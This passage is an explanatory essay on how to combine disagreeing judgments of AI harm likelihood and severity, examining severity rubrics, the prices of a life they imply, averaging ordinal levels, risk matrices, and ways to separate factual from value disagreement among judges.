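# Combining Disagreeing Judgments of How Severe an AI Harm Is

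## What a judgment of severity contains

Risk assessment for artificial intelligence (AI) depends heavily on human judgment. Governments, companies and researchers ask groups of people how likely a given harm is and how bad it would be, then combine the answers into a single figure or a ranking. The answers often differ, partly because people expect different things to happen and partly because they disagree about what matters.

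Here, a *judge* is anyone the organisers ask for a judgment, whether an expert or a person exposed to the harm. A *panel* is the group of judges whose answers they combine, and *pooling* means using a formula to combine several judgments into one.

### Why people have to judge

Harm A is teenagers becoming emotionally dependent on a companion chatbot, a program built for conversations that feel personal. Harm B is AI-written fraud that empties people's savings accounts. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts harm A under "overreliance and unsafe use" and harm B under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

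There is evidence of both emotional harm from chatbots and harm from scams, but it has important gaps. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) records emotional harms among adult and teenage users but notes that there is little scientific research on minors. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find many documented cases of scams but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

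Counting reported cases does not fill the gap. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count mixes up how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the system, and how often each use does harm. Their detailed example is conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries covered many people, so those twelve represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

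They then built a better estimate from usage figures and rates that OpenAI had published. Harmful conversations rose by two thirds, from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but all conversations of this kind rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to a third. Anyone who saw only the number of harmful conversations would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to use. Even the better estimate assumes that ChatGPT is typical of every chatbot and does not separate teenagers from adults. A count of harm A would probably be less reliable still, because emotional dependence seldom leads to a news story or a lawsuit. Fraud is also hard to count, because attackers do not declare themselves and victims rarely report failed attempts. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend.

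The systems also change while people are measuring them. In the self-harm case, the estimated share of acceptable replies from ChatGPT's default model was about 40% until July 2025, 80% in August and September, and 92% from October, so a failure rate measured in June was out of date by the end of the year. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) contrast AI models with a power grid, where engineers can diagram the generators, transformers and breakers and combine their known failure rates. Modern AI models can't be divided into components like that, and developers keep altering them through further training and new releases. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend estimating likelihood and severity in coarse bands, each spanning perhaps a factor of ten, rather than as precise probabilities.

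Some outcomes have no record. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give the example of someone using an AI system to create a bioweapon. A frequentist, who reads probability as a share of observed cases, may give an unobserved event a probability of zero. A Bayesian starts from a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives, which gives a probability above zero. A company that takes the frequentist view therefore has a reason to collect little data, since harms it never observes count as impossible. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), drawing on older risk-analysis literature, sensibly advises keeping unprecedented outcomes on the list so that assessors do not overlook the rare and severe ones.

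Laboratory testing is of limited help. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes test environments close to real-world conditions as intractable, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats benchmark scores as insufficient for modelling risk. The remaining source of data is expert judgment, which the 2026 paper considers viable and which analysts already use in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies.

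Mengesha and colleagues still treat expert judgment as a fallback, ranking it below direct measurement and below estimates pieced together from partial data. They would give no estimate if the experts' plausible range spanned more than a factor of a hundred, or if the experts could not agree. But organisers who pool answers produce a number however much the judges disagree.

### From hazard to valuation

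A *hazard* is a source of possible harm. For harm A, it might be a chatbot that agrees with whatever a lonely fifteen-year-old types, at any hour of the night. A *consequence* is what then happens to people. In this case, the teenager stops seeing friends, sleeps badly, and panics when the service goes down. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as a chain of events leading from hazard to harm. They separately estimate how often the chain starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much damage follows if it does. For cyberattacks, they estimate how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how often each step of an attack succeeds, and what a successful attack costs. The same method would suit harm B. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time,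 and harm A may be one of those.

*Likelihood* is the probability that a stated harm occurs within a stated period and scenario. Two judges who assume different periods or scenarios will seem to disagree when they may not. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that rain fell on 40% of similar days in the past or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day. On the second reading, a shower at some point is almost certain. Similarly, the chance that one chatbot conversation does harm is tiny, but the chance that some conversation does harm during the year is far higher. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses a period of five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious risks, because malicious threats change faster.

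*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, which depends on the consequences and on how people value them. A judge who scores severity therefore has to predict the consequences, such as how long the dependence will last and what it will do to schoolwork and friendships. The score also reflects the judge's *valuation*, a judgment of how much a given consequence matters compared with others.

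Valuation is hard to standardise because harms have no common unit. Money, the usual candidate, works tolerably for an emptied savings account, although Gasiola and colleagues point out that the economic value of property may not capture what it is worth to its owner. Money works badly for other harms. When the European Commission assessed the likely impact of the EU AI Act, it concluded that nobody could quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts still put a sum on such harms when they have to. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully sent abroad, a figure that reflects a decision about what the wrong deserved rather than a measurement.

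Disagreements about severity therefore come in two kinds. If one judge expects the teenagers' dependence to fade within months and another expects it to last into adulthood, they have a *factual disagreement*. Better evidence could in principle settle it, and a study that followed the teenagers for ten years would help a lot. Now suppose both judges expect a year of withdrawal from friends followed by recovery, but one thinks this is less bad than losing £5,000 of savings and the other thinks it is much worse. They have a *value disagreement*, which remains even when judges agree on what happens. If each judge gives only a single severity score, the scores don't show which kind of disagreement they have.

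### Likelihood times impact

Official definitions of risk join the two quantities without quite fixing how. In NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, risk is a function of the magnitude of a harm and its likelihood. EU legislators defined it in the AI Act as "the combination" of probability and severity, and Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for working that combination out. The simplest reading is multiplication:

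risk = likelihood × severity

Practitioners often call severity "impact". When a hazard could lead to several outcomes, the analyst multiplies each outcome's probability by its severity and adds the results. For example, a 30% chance of losing €1,000 and a 70% chance of losing nothing give an expected loss of €300. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by expected harm and allocate effort in proportion to it.

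Other organisations show likelihood and impact separately. The UK Government plots risks on a grid with five bands of likelihood, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and five of impact, from minor to catastrophic. It rates a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic, with a likelihood of 5–25%. Emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations use the grid to compare threats and decide what to prepare for. The grid leaves out AI as such, because officials class its evolving impact as a "chronic" risk and assess it by a separate method. The security minister Dan Jarvis said in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the science department also keeps a register of AI risks, which includes scenarios of losing control of AI systems.

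The result can decide what AI companies may sell and on what terms. NIST advises organisations to give their highest risks the most urgent attention, and to stop developing or deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable until they can manage them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express their estimates as scores, grids or probability distributions. Developers must also apply criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Under the AI Act, a company whose system is on the high-risk list can avoid the stricter rules if it successfully argues that the system poses no significant risk in practice. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which firms choose whichever reading of probability or severity gives the lowest result. This is one reason to care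 about who the judges are and how the organisers combine their answers.

Multiplying probability by severity can give the same score to risks that many people would not treat alike. On a ten-point scale, a 1% chance of the worst possible harm scores 0.1, and so does a 10% chance of a harm rated 1. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU's legislators also distinguished between such risks, banning some practices, such as most live facial recognition by police in public places, because of what those practices do to people's rights, without calculating how often harm would follow. The product is still useful for ordering a long list, but it should not be the only number a decision-maker sees.

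### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben are two imaginary judges on a panel. Both are answering about the next five years, assuming companies and governments carry on as they do now. The organisers have fixed in advance how many teenagers must become dependent, or how many accounts must be emptied, for the harm to count as having occurred. Severity runs from 0 to 10.

| Judge | Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity |
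|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A: teenagers' dependence on a chatbot | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Ben | A: teenagers' dependence on a chatbot | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Ana | B: AI-written savings fraud | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Ben | B: AI-written savings fraud | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |

Someone who saw only the last column would think that Ana and Ben agreed about everything. Both put harm B ahead of harm A, and by the same margin. But Ana thinks harm A will very probably happen and will be fairly mild, while Ben thinks it unlikely and grave. Ana might be content with a cheap measure that reaches every user. Ben might want strong protection against a case that will probably never arise. (The column also assumes that an 8 is four times as bad as a 2, which neither judge may have meant.)

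Because the wording is fixed, the gap between 0.8 and 0.2 is a factual disagreement, and in five years one of the two will look more accurate. The gap between 2 and 8 is harder to interpret, because Ben may expect worse consequences than Ana does, or he may expect the same ones but consider them more serious.

### Combining the answers

Organisers have three main ways of combining such answers into one. *Equal weighting* counts every judge the same, which for likelihoods and severity scores usually means taking the plain average.

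*Performance weighting* gives more influence to judges who do well on *seed questions*, which are questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Much of the test measures *calibration*, or how closely the probabilities a judge gives to claims match how often those claims turn out to be true.

In a *Delphi* process, judges answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The process is meant to clear up misunderstandings and reveal real disagreements, which is why Saeri and colleagues chose it for their study of 272 experts.

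All three can produce a figure for harm A. If Ana and Ben differ only about what will happen, that figure is an estimate, and events may show whether it was accurate. If they differ about how much a teenager's lost year matters, no event will show that 8 was right and 2 was wrong, and the figure looks more like a compromise or the result of a vote. Real panels probably have both kinds of disagreement. What should a combined number mean when the judges differ about facts, values, or both?

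## Severity scales and the trade-offs hidden in them

Nobody told Ana and Ben what a 2 or an 8 meant, so part of the gap between their scores may come from using the same numbers differently. Organisers can reduce that problem with a *severity rubric*, a table that defines each severity level for each kind of harm. Judges then look up an outcome's level instead of inventing a number. But whoever writes the table has to decide how large a financial loss belongs at the same level as a given number of deaths.

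### Reading the rubric

Saeri and colleagues gave their panel a rubric with five levels and ten kinds of harm. The table below condenses four of these. The others are infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, and human and civil rights.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
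| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most | Contained leak of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million, or worse |
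| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse, or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, has published the question it asked judges. For each risk, judges split 100 points among the five levels of harm to estimate how likely each level was over the next five years. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, judges had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

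Suppose AI-written fraud takes $5,000 from each of 20,000 people. The total is $100 million, the scale's threshold for "severe". The scale's designers set that threshold, so the judge doesn't have to decide how bad the loss is.

Everything on a row counts as equally bad. A $100 million fraud ranks equally with 100 deaths and an authoritarian takeover, while election interference ranks equally with a $10,000 loss. Because only the highest level counts, a disaster that is "severe" in all ten columns scores no higher than one that is "severe" in a single column. A dollar lost counts the same whoever loses it, so emptying 20,000 savings accounts scores the same as taking the same sum from one bank.

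### Where the levels came from

The columns come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) separated tangible harms, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible ones such as bias or a violated right. They left severity for later work. An older CSET taxonomy on the AI Incident Database did grade severity, but in a single field. Its top grade, "critical", covered many deaths or serious disruption of financial, social or political interests on a national scale, implicitly treating the two as equally severe.

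Simon Mylius supplied the levels while building a tool that uses a language model to grade reported AI incidents. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) explicitly declined to claim that a level in one column equals the same level in another, because each column was meant only to rank harms of its own kind. The scale later shrank from 0–10 to 1–5, according to an update note for the AI Incident Tracker (2025), the public version of the tool. This may be why many rubric cells seem to combine two levels, such as "systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions".

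Saeri and colleagues needed a single scale to compare 24 risks as different as discrimination and cyberattacks. Using one scale introduced the equivalence that Mylius had disclaimed.

They also inherited a gap in covering psychological harm, which matters for harm A, teenagers' dependence on a chatbot. Hoffmann and Frase had listed psychological harm as an intangible harm but left it out of the taxonomy they applied to real incidents, giving priority to harms that were frequent, of wide policy interest and fairly easy to assess. None of the rubric's ten columns covers it either. A judge who expects a million teenagers to lose a year of friendships has no obvious row to look up, unless some of the teenagers are also physically harmed.

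This may have affected the results. "Overreliance and unsafe use", the category that includes harm A, ranked eighth when all the experts picked their top concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been weighing things the rubric doesn't fully capture, or that risks outside their own field seemed more striking. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now has a column for psychological harm.

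### The price of a death

Because each row of the rubric includes both deaths and dollars, readers can calculate the dollar value it implies for a death. The simplest way is to divide the dollar amount at one end of a row's band by the number of deaths at the same end of its band.

| Point on the scale | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of "substantial" | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
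| Top of "substantial" | 99 | $100 million | About $1 million |
| Top of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Floor of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Government figures for the "value of a statistical life" offer a comparison. They measure what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their risk by one in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current official figure, which the department updates for prices and incomes.

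The official value of $14.2 million per death is about 14 times the price the rubric implies at "substantial", 142 times the price at the floor of "catastrophic" and 1,420 times the price at the top of "severe". At the official value, eight deaths would outweigh the largest financial loss in the "substantial" band. A million deaths would come to $14.2 trillion, and a loss of $100 billion would equal about 7,000 deaths.

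This comparison has limits. The US figure comes from small changes in risk, mostly faced by Americans, and may not apply to a million deaths around the world. The bands are also wide. One death shares a row with a loss of $100 million, and 99 deaths share it with a loss of $1 million, so the rubric doesn't set an exact price for a life even within a level. But no single value of a life would reproduce the table. The implied price falls by a factor of a hundred between the top of "substantial" and the top of "severe", then rises tenfold at the next threshold, and it's hard to think of a moral view that would justify this.

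A severity scale that assigns a low dollar value to each death makes financial harms look worse by comparison. One expert, rating discrimination by AI systems, thought that even with pragmatic mitigations the toll would be at least 100 lives over five years, and that keeping the cost below $20 billion a year would be difficult. A hundred deaths is the minimum for "severe". Five years at $20 billion is $100 billion, the minimum for "catastrophic", so the financial cost determines the score under the highest-level rule.

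### Problems the study admits

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that anchors on the same row may not be equivalent. Their example is authoritarian lock-in, meaning a regime that nobody can later remove, which shares a row with one million deaths but might belong closer to a hundred million. They also suspect that some judges concentrated on financial harm because it is easy to quantify.

Six experts tested the survey while thinking aloud, and they objected that the original $10 billion floor for a catastrophic financial loss was too low. Some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team raised the floor to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss now has no level. They considered adding a sixth level but decided that the extra effort for judges would outweigh the gain in precision. Raising the floor also unintentionally multiplied the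 implied price of a death at that threshold by ten.

The rubric has no column for harm to AI systems or to animals. For the risk that AI systems might have interests, experts were told to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it as they saw fit, which they found difficult. Saeri and colleagues dropped this risk from their charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant. They think the study probably undercounts harm to animals too.

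One expert judge also asked whether to count the total harm or the difference from a world without AI. The expert's example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works worse for some patients, some of whom die waiting for a transplant. Whether the formula caused those deaths depends on what doctors would have used instead, perhaps an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance might not cover. The rubric specifies how bad 50 deaths are, but not how to decide which deaths to attribute to AI.

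If every judge followed the rubric faithfully, their own views about deaths and dollars would not affect the scores. Ana and Ben would give the same score whenever they agreed about what would happen, so any remaining gap between them would be factual. This is useful, but the combined score would still reflect the values of the rubric's designers, and every judge on a panel could give the same score even if none of them would defend it.

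Real judges don't apply the table so uniformly. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently graded ten past incidents in ten harm columns, working from the same reports. Their agreement was 0.31, conventionally labelled "fair", on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and large differences are penalised more than small ones. Ten incidents is a small sample, and incomplete reports probably explain some of the disagreement. But these reviewers only had to grade past events, so judges who also have to predict the next five years are unlikely to agree more closely.

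### Averaging the levels

The five levels form an *ordinal scale*, which puts harms in order without measuring how far apart they are. Places in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the runner-up lost by a second or a minute. On an *interval scale*, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences. Deaths and dollars also have a true zero, so it makes sense to call one loss twice as large as another.

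An ordinary average needs at least an interval scale. MIT FutureTech nevertheless averages the levels to get what it calls expected severity. If *p*₁ is the probability of "negligible", *p*₂ of "minor" and so on, then:

expected severity = 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

In the example given in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic:

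(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

The formula assumes that going from "negligible" to "minor" is exactly as bad as going from "severe" to "catastrophic". A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3. A risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm also scores 3, because (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 5) = 3. But the first risk kills at most 99 people, while the second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million, so its expected toll is over 500,000 deaths.

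Different numbers would break the tie. With values of 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for the five levels, the certain harm scores 10 and the gamble scores 500. With values of 1, 4, 6, 7 and 8, the certain harm scores 6 and the gamble 4.5. Both sets keep the levels in the right order, so the rubric provides no basis for choosing between them. Someone has to make a value judgment about how much worse each level is than the last.

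There is some justification for using plain numbers from 1 to 5. Up to "severe", the upper limit of each financial band is a hundred times the one below, so each step up in level multiplies the loss by roughly the same amount. But averaging the levels is then like averaging the number of zeros in each loss instead of the losses themselves, which understates rare disasters.

The effect shows up in the study's own figures. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tie for the highest expected severity, at 3.49, although the panel gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. False information scores 3.44 with a 12.8% chance. A gap of 0.05 between first and fifth place therefore conceals a difference of almost nine percentage points in the chance of the worst outcome. (The margins of error on these percentages overlap, so the true difference may be smaller.)

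The probability of reaching a given level or worse doesn't depend on the spacing, but it does depend on the choice of cut-off. MIT FutureTech plots expected severity against the chance of at least substantial harm. The certain harm has a 100% chance of being substantial or worse, and the gamble has a 50% chance. If the cut-off is "catastrophic", the chances are zero and 50%. Saeri and colleagues also report the chance of catastrophic harm, and they acknowledge that small changes in the rubric's anchors could move individual risks across the 10% line they use for comparison.

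Expected severity, unlike severity itself, already includes likelihood. A judge who thinks a harm will probably never happen puts most of the points on "negligible", which lowers the score. Multiplying that score by the chance of harm would count that probability twice.

### The case against risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a grid that assigns a priority, often shown by colour, to each combination of a likelihood band and a severity band. The UK Government's grid of national risks uses the same kind of bands. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed such grids mathematically and found that they can give very different risks the same rating and even rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

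Suppose a risk matrix divides likelihood at 10% and losses at $10 million. Risks above both lines are red, risks below both are green, and the rest are amber. A 9% chance of losing $9 million is green, while an 11% chance of losing $1 million is amber. Yet the expected loss is $810,000 for the green risk and $110,000 for the amber one, so a manager who dealt with amber risks first would address the smaller risk before the larger one.

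In this example, the more likely loss is also the smaller one. Cox showed that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when more likely losses tend to be less severe. AI risks may well follow this pattern, since scams have so far been far more common than engineered pandemics and are less severe.

The Delphi study avoids half of the problem, because its judges gave probabilities instead of choosing a likelihood band. But its severity bands are still very wide. "Severe" covers 100 to a million deaths, a factor of ten thousand, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues suggested bands spanning perhaps a factor of ten. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing such levels with real quantities and probability distributions. That would suit harm B, where a judge could estimate dollars lost, but it would help much less with an authoritarian takeover, which has no natural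 unit.

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, notes that people often defend matrices as the only approach available. Talbot (2018), a risk-management practitioner, adds that they produce quick results and some consistency, and that the discussion they provoke is sometimes worth more than the rating. Saeri and colleagues likewise say that they needed some rubric to cover such different harms and used the best they could find. They think a better one would require a separate study to agree on the scale.

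An Oxford meeting on AI risk tiers, reported by AIGI (2025), took the middle position of using numbers for the risks that analysts can model and a systematic qualitative method for the rest. Talbot points out that Cox also advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgments built into them, rather than banning them.

The defenders are right that a rough common scale is better than none. Without a rubric, nobody can check whether two judges mean the same thing by "catastrophic". With a published table, a critic can at least calculate that a death is worth $10,000 on that scale, and object. The need for a common scale is a weaker reason to average its levels, because organisers can collect rubric-based judgments and report the probability of each level without calculating a mean.

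### One level or a hundred points

Asking each judge to name one severity level per risk is quick, but the answers are hard to interpret. A judge who answers "substantial" might mean the most likely level, the average of several possibilities, or the worst outcome that seems realistic. JPT, a petroleum-industry journal, also lists "centering bias", the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, among the known faults of risk matrices.

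Splitting 100 points shows what a single level would hide. Suppose two judges both answer "substantial" when they can choose only one level.

| Judge | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 40 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 3.0 |

The first judge is fairly sure what will happen. The second expects either very little harm or a catastrophe, and chose "substantial" only because it lies in the middle. A regulator might respond to the first judgment with routine safeguards and to the second with an emergency plan. Saeri and colleagues chose the 100-point format to preserve this kind of information, but readers still lose it if they look only at the final column.

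This format takes more work for the judges. Rating all 24 risks under both of the study's scenarios would take 240 numbers, although experts rated only the risks they knew about. The format also can't show which column of the rubric a judge had in mind. For discrimination, one expert put 70 points on "substantial" and 30 on "severe", citing financial losses as well as "systemic discrimination affecting millions". The rubric places systemic discrimination under "minor". The financial losses may have pushed the rating up, or the expert may have considered discrimination against millions of people worse than the rubric's designers did.

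## Telling disagreement about facts from disagreement about values

Two judges can give different severity scores because they disagree about facts, disagree about values, understood the question differently, or used the scale differently. Organisers need to know which, because the remedies differ. A new study may correct a bad forecast, and better wording may clear up a misreading, but neither will make two people care equally about a teenager losing a year of friendships.

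### Why scores differ

Ana gave harm A, teenagers' dependence on a chatbot, a severity of 2, and Ben gave it 8. They may simply expect different consequences, Ana a few bad months and Ben several years of isolation.

Or they may have answered different questions. Ana may have pictured a typical dependent teenager, and Ben the worst affected. Changing the question can change the answers a lot, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* shows. The institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. By the end of the project, the sceptics' median probability was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. But when the question covered a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% and 40%. Two judges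 who agree about almost everything could therefore give very different answers to a vague question about AI disasters if one read it narrowly and the other broadly.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found misreadings of this sort in a dataset where 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Raters were told to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, a case the instructions didn't clearly cover.

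Judges also use rating scales differently. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of how language models harm disabled people, four raters scored the harmfulness of prompts. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. One rater's 2 may have meant much the same as another's 4, or one of them may have taken all of these harms more seriously. Carelessness is a separate problem because a tired judge's scores vary erratically, while a habit of avoiding the top of the scale affects scores consistently.

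Judges who make the same forecast, and who read the question and use the scale in the same way, can still disagree about values. They may weigh harms differently, such as a year of loneliness against the loss of £5,000 in savings. They may disagree about whose harm counts, for example whether to include animals or people not yet born. They may also disagree about how much it matters how harm is distributed. A thousand teenagers who each lose a year and 12,000 who each lose a month have lost the same total time, but some judges would find the concentrated harm worse. Judges may also have different attitudes to extreme outcomes, so that a cautious judge considers a gamble with many lives much worse than a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths.

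### Testing for each source

Organisers can describe a fixed outcome in a short story, or *vignette*, and ask only how bad it is. Suppose a fifteen-year-old talks to a chatbot for three hours every night for a year. She stops seeing her two closest friends and her grades fall, but by seventeen she has new friends and her grades have recovered. If Ana and Ben both give this a 5, their original gap probably came from different forecasts or different readings of the question. If they still say 2 and 8, the cause is more likely to be their values or how they use the scale. To find out which, organisers can ask how large a loss of savings would be equally bad for the girl's family. If Ana says £1,000 and Ben says £50,000, different habits with a ten-point scale can't explain the gap.

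Judges may not accept the vignette as written, though. Ben may assume that a year like that still affects a person at thirty, whatever the story says about her at seventeen. The story also involves only one girl and a fixed outcome. Testing judges' views about how harm should be distributed would take vignettes with several victims, and testing their attitudes to extreme outcomes would take vignettes with stated odds.

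Ana and Ben gave likelihood separately from severity, and their answers of 0.8 and 0.2 already show one factual disagreement. But likelihood covers only whether the harm occurs. The organisers should also ask about its consequences, such as what share of dependent teenagers will still be isolated two years later. If Ana says 5% and Ben says 60%, much of their gap in severity is factual too. This approach fails if a judge's values influence the probability they give.

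To measure noise, organisers can repeat some questions a few weeks later. If a judge answers the same question twice, half the squared difference between the answers estimates the variance of that judge's noise:

noise variance ≈ average of (first answer − second answer)² ÷ 2

If Ben says 8 in March and 6 in April, he contributes 2² ÷ 2 = 2 to the noise estimate. Suppose the average over the whole panel is also 2, and the variance between judges' scores in a single round is 8. Noise then accounts for about a quarter of the spread. Noise would be unlikely to explain a six-point gap between Ana and Ben, especially if the gap reappeared in April. Repeat scoring can also mislead. Judges may remember their first answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A stable habit or misreading will recur in both rounds, so repeat scoring won't detect it. If news changes a judge's mind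 between rounds, the change looks like noise.

Another option is to ask each judge what evidence would change the answer. Ana might say that a study finding lasting depression among former users would raise the 2 to a 6. Ben might say that no study would lower the 8, because losing a year of friendships at fifteen is serious even if everything turns out well. These answers suggest that Ana's rating depends on a factual belief and Ben's on a value. But Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision and may construct an explanation afterwards.

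Oesterling and colleagues therefore infer each rater's reasons from the ratings. They fit a simple model that predicts a rater's "unsafe" labels from features of the text, such as a mention of drugs or a refusal by the chatbot. To test the method, they told a language model to treat content about weapons as safe, then separately told it to treat content about drugs as safe. The method correctly identified the difference from the labels alone. It needs many ratings from each person, so it would be useless for Ana and Ben, who have given two severity scores each.

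The last test is to share the evidence and see whether the spread shrinks. If Ana and Ben read the same ten-year study and move to 4 and 5, most of their disagreement was probably about facts. Saeri and colleagues hoped their Delphi rounds would reduce "artificial disagreement" this way. But Ana might also move towards Ben's rating because he sounds more confident.

A factual disagreement can outlast any evidence that a panel will see in time to use it, so a spread that doesn't shrink doesn't prove that the panel disagrees about values. The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute project spent eight weeks on a question about what would happen, and could summarise each other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median only went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would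 change their minds. Their own forecasts implied that one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the view that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

### Hard cases

Some judges doubt that emotional dependence is a harm, since people also depend on friends and spouses. A teenager might be miserable without the chatbot but sleep well, keep up with schoolwork and still see friends. Ana might score this case 0, while Ben might score it 5 because he thinks affection from a machine is a poor substitute for affection from a person. Both accept the same description of the teenager, so they disagree about values. The organisers could remove the disagreement by defining dependence as a condition that damages sleep, schoolwork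 or friendships, but that would exclude the case Ben cares about. Oesterling and colleagues make a similar point about safety rules, where clearing up an ambiguity often means choosing whose values to write down.

Disagreement about harm to AI systems is harder to classify. A judge who gives a low score could think that these systems feel nothing, or that their feelings would matter little. Organisers can separate the two by asking how likely it is that a system can suffer and then, if it can, how bad a given kind of suffering would be. But a factual disagreement is usually recognised by the fact that evidence could settle it, and it isn't clear what evidence would settle how likely a system is to suffer. Judges can also misread the question. Several of the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed said that their ratings of this risk reflected uncertainty about how the question was framed.

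A third difficulty arises when a judge inflates a probability out of caution. Suppose Ben believed that harm A had a 20% chance of occurring but wrote 50%, because failing to protect children seemed worse than raising a false alarm. His score, likelihood times severity, would rise from 1.6 to 4.0. It would count his concern for children twice, once in the severity and again in the probability, which was supposed to be a forecast.

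Offering judges a bet might show whether the probabilities they report match what they believe. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated the odds people will accept as a sign of what they believe, provided the stakes are small compared with their wealth but large enough to interest them. A judge who thinks a harm has a 20% chance of happening should want to win at least £4 for every £1 staked on it. If Ben reports 50% but refuses an even bet that the harm will happen, his report probably includes some caution.

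### Inductive risk

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether caution of this kind is a mistake or an unavoidable part of science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it is unavoidable. The argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so to accept one is to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
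3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
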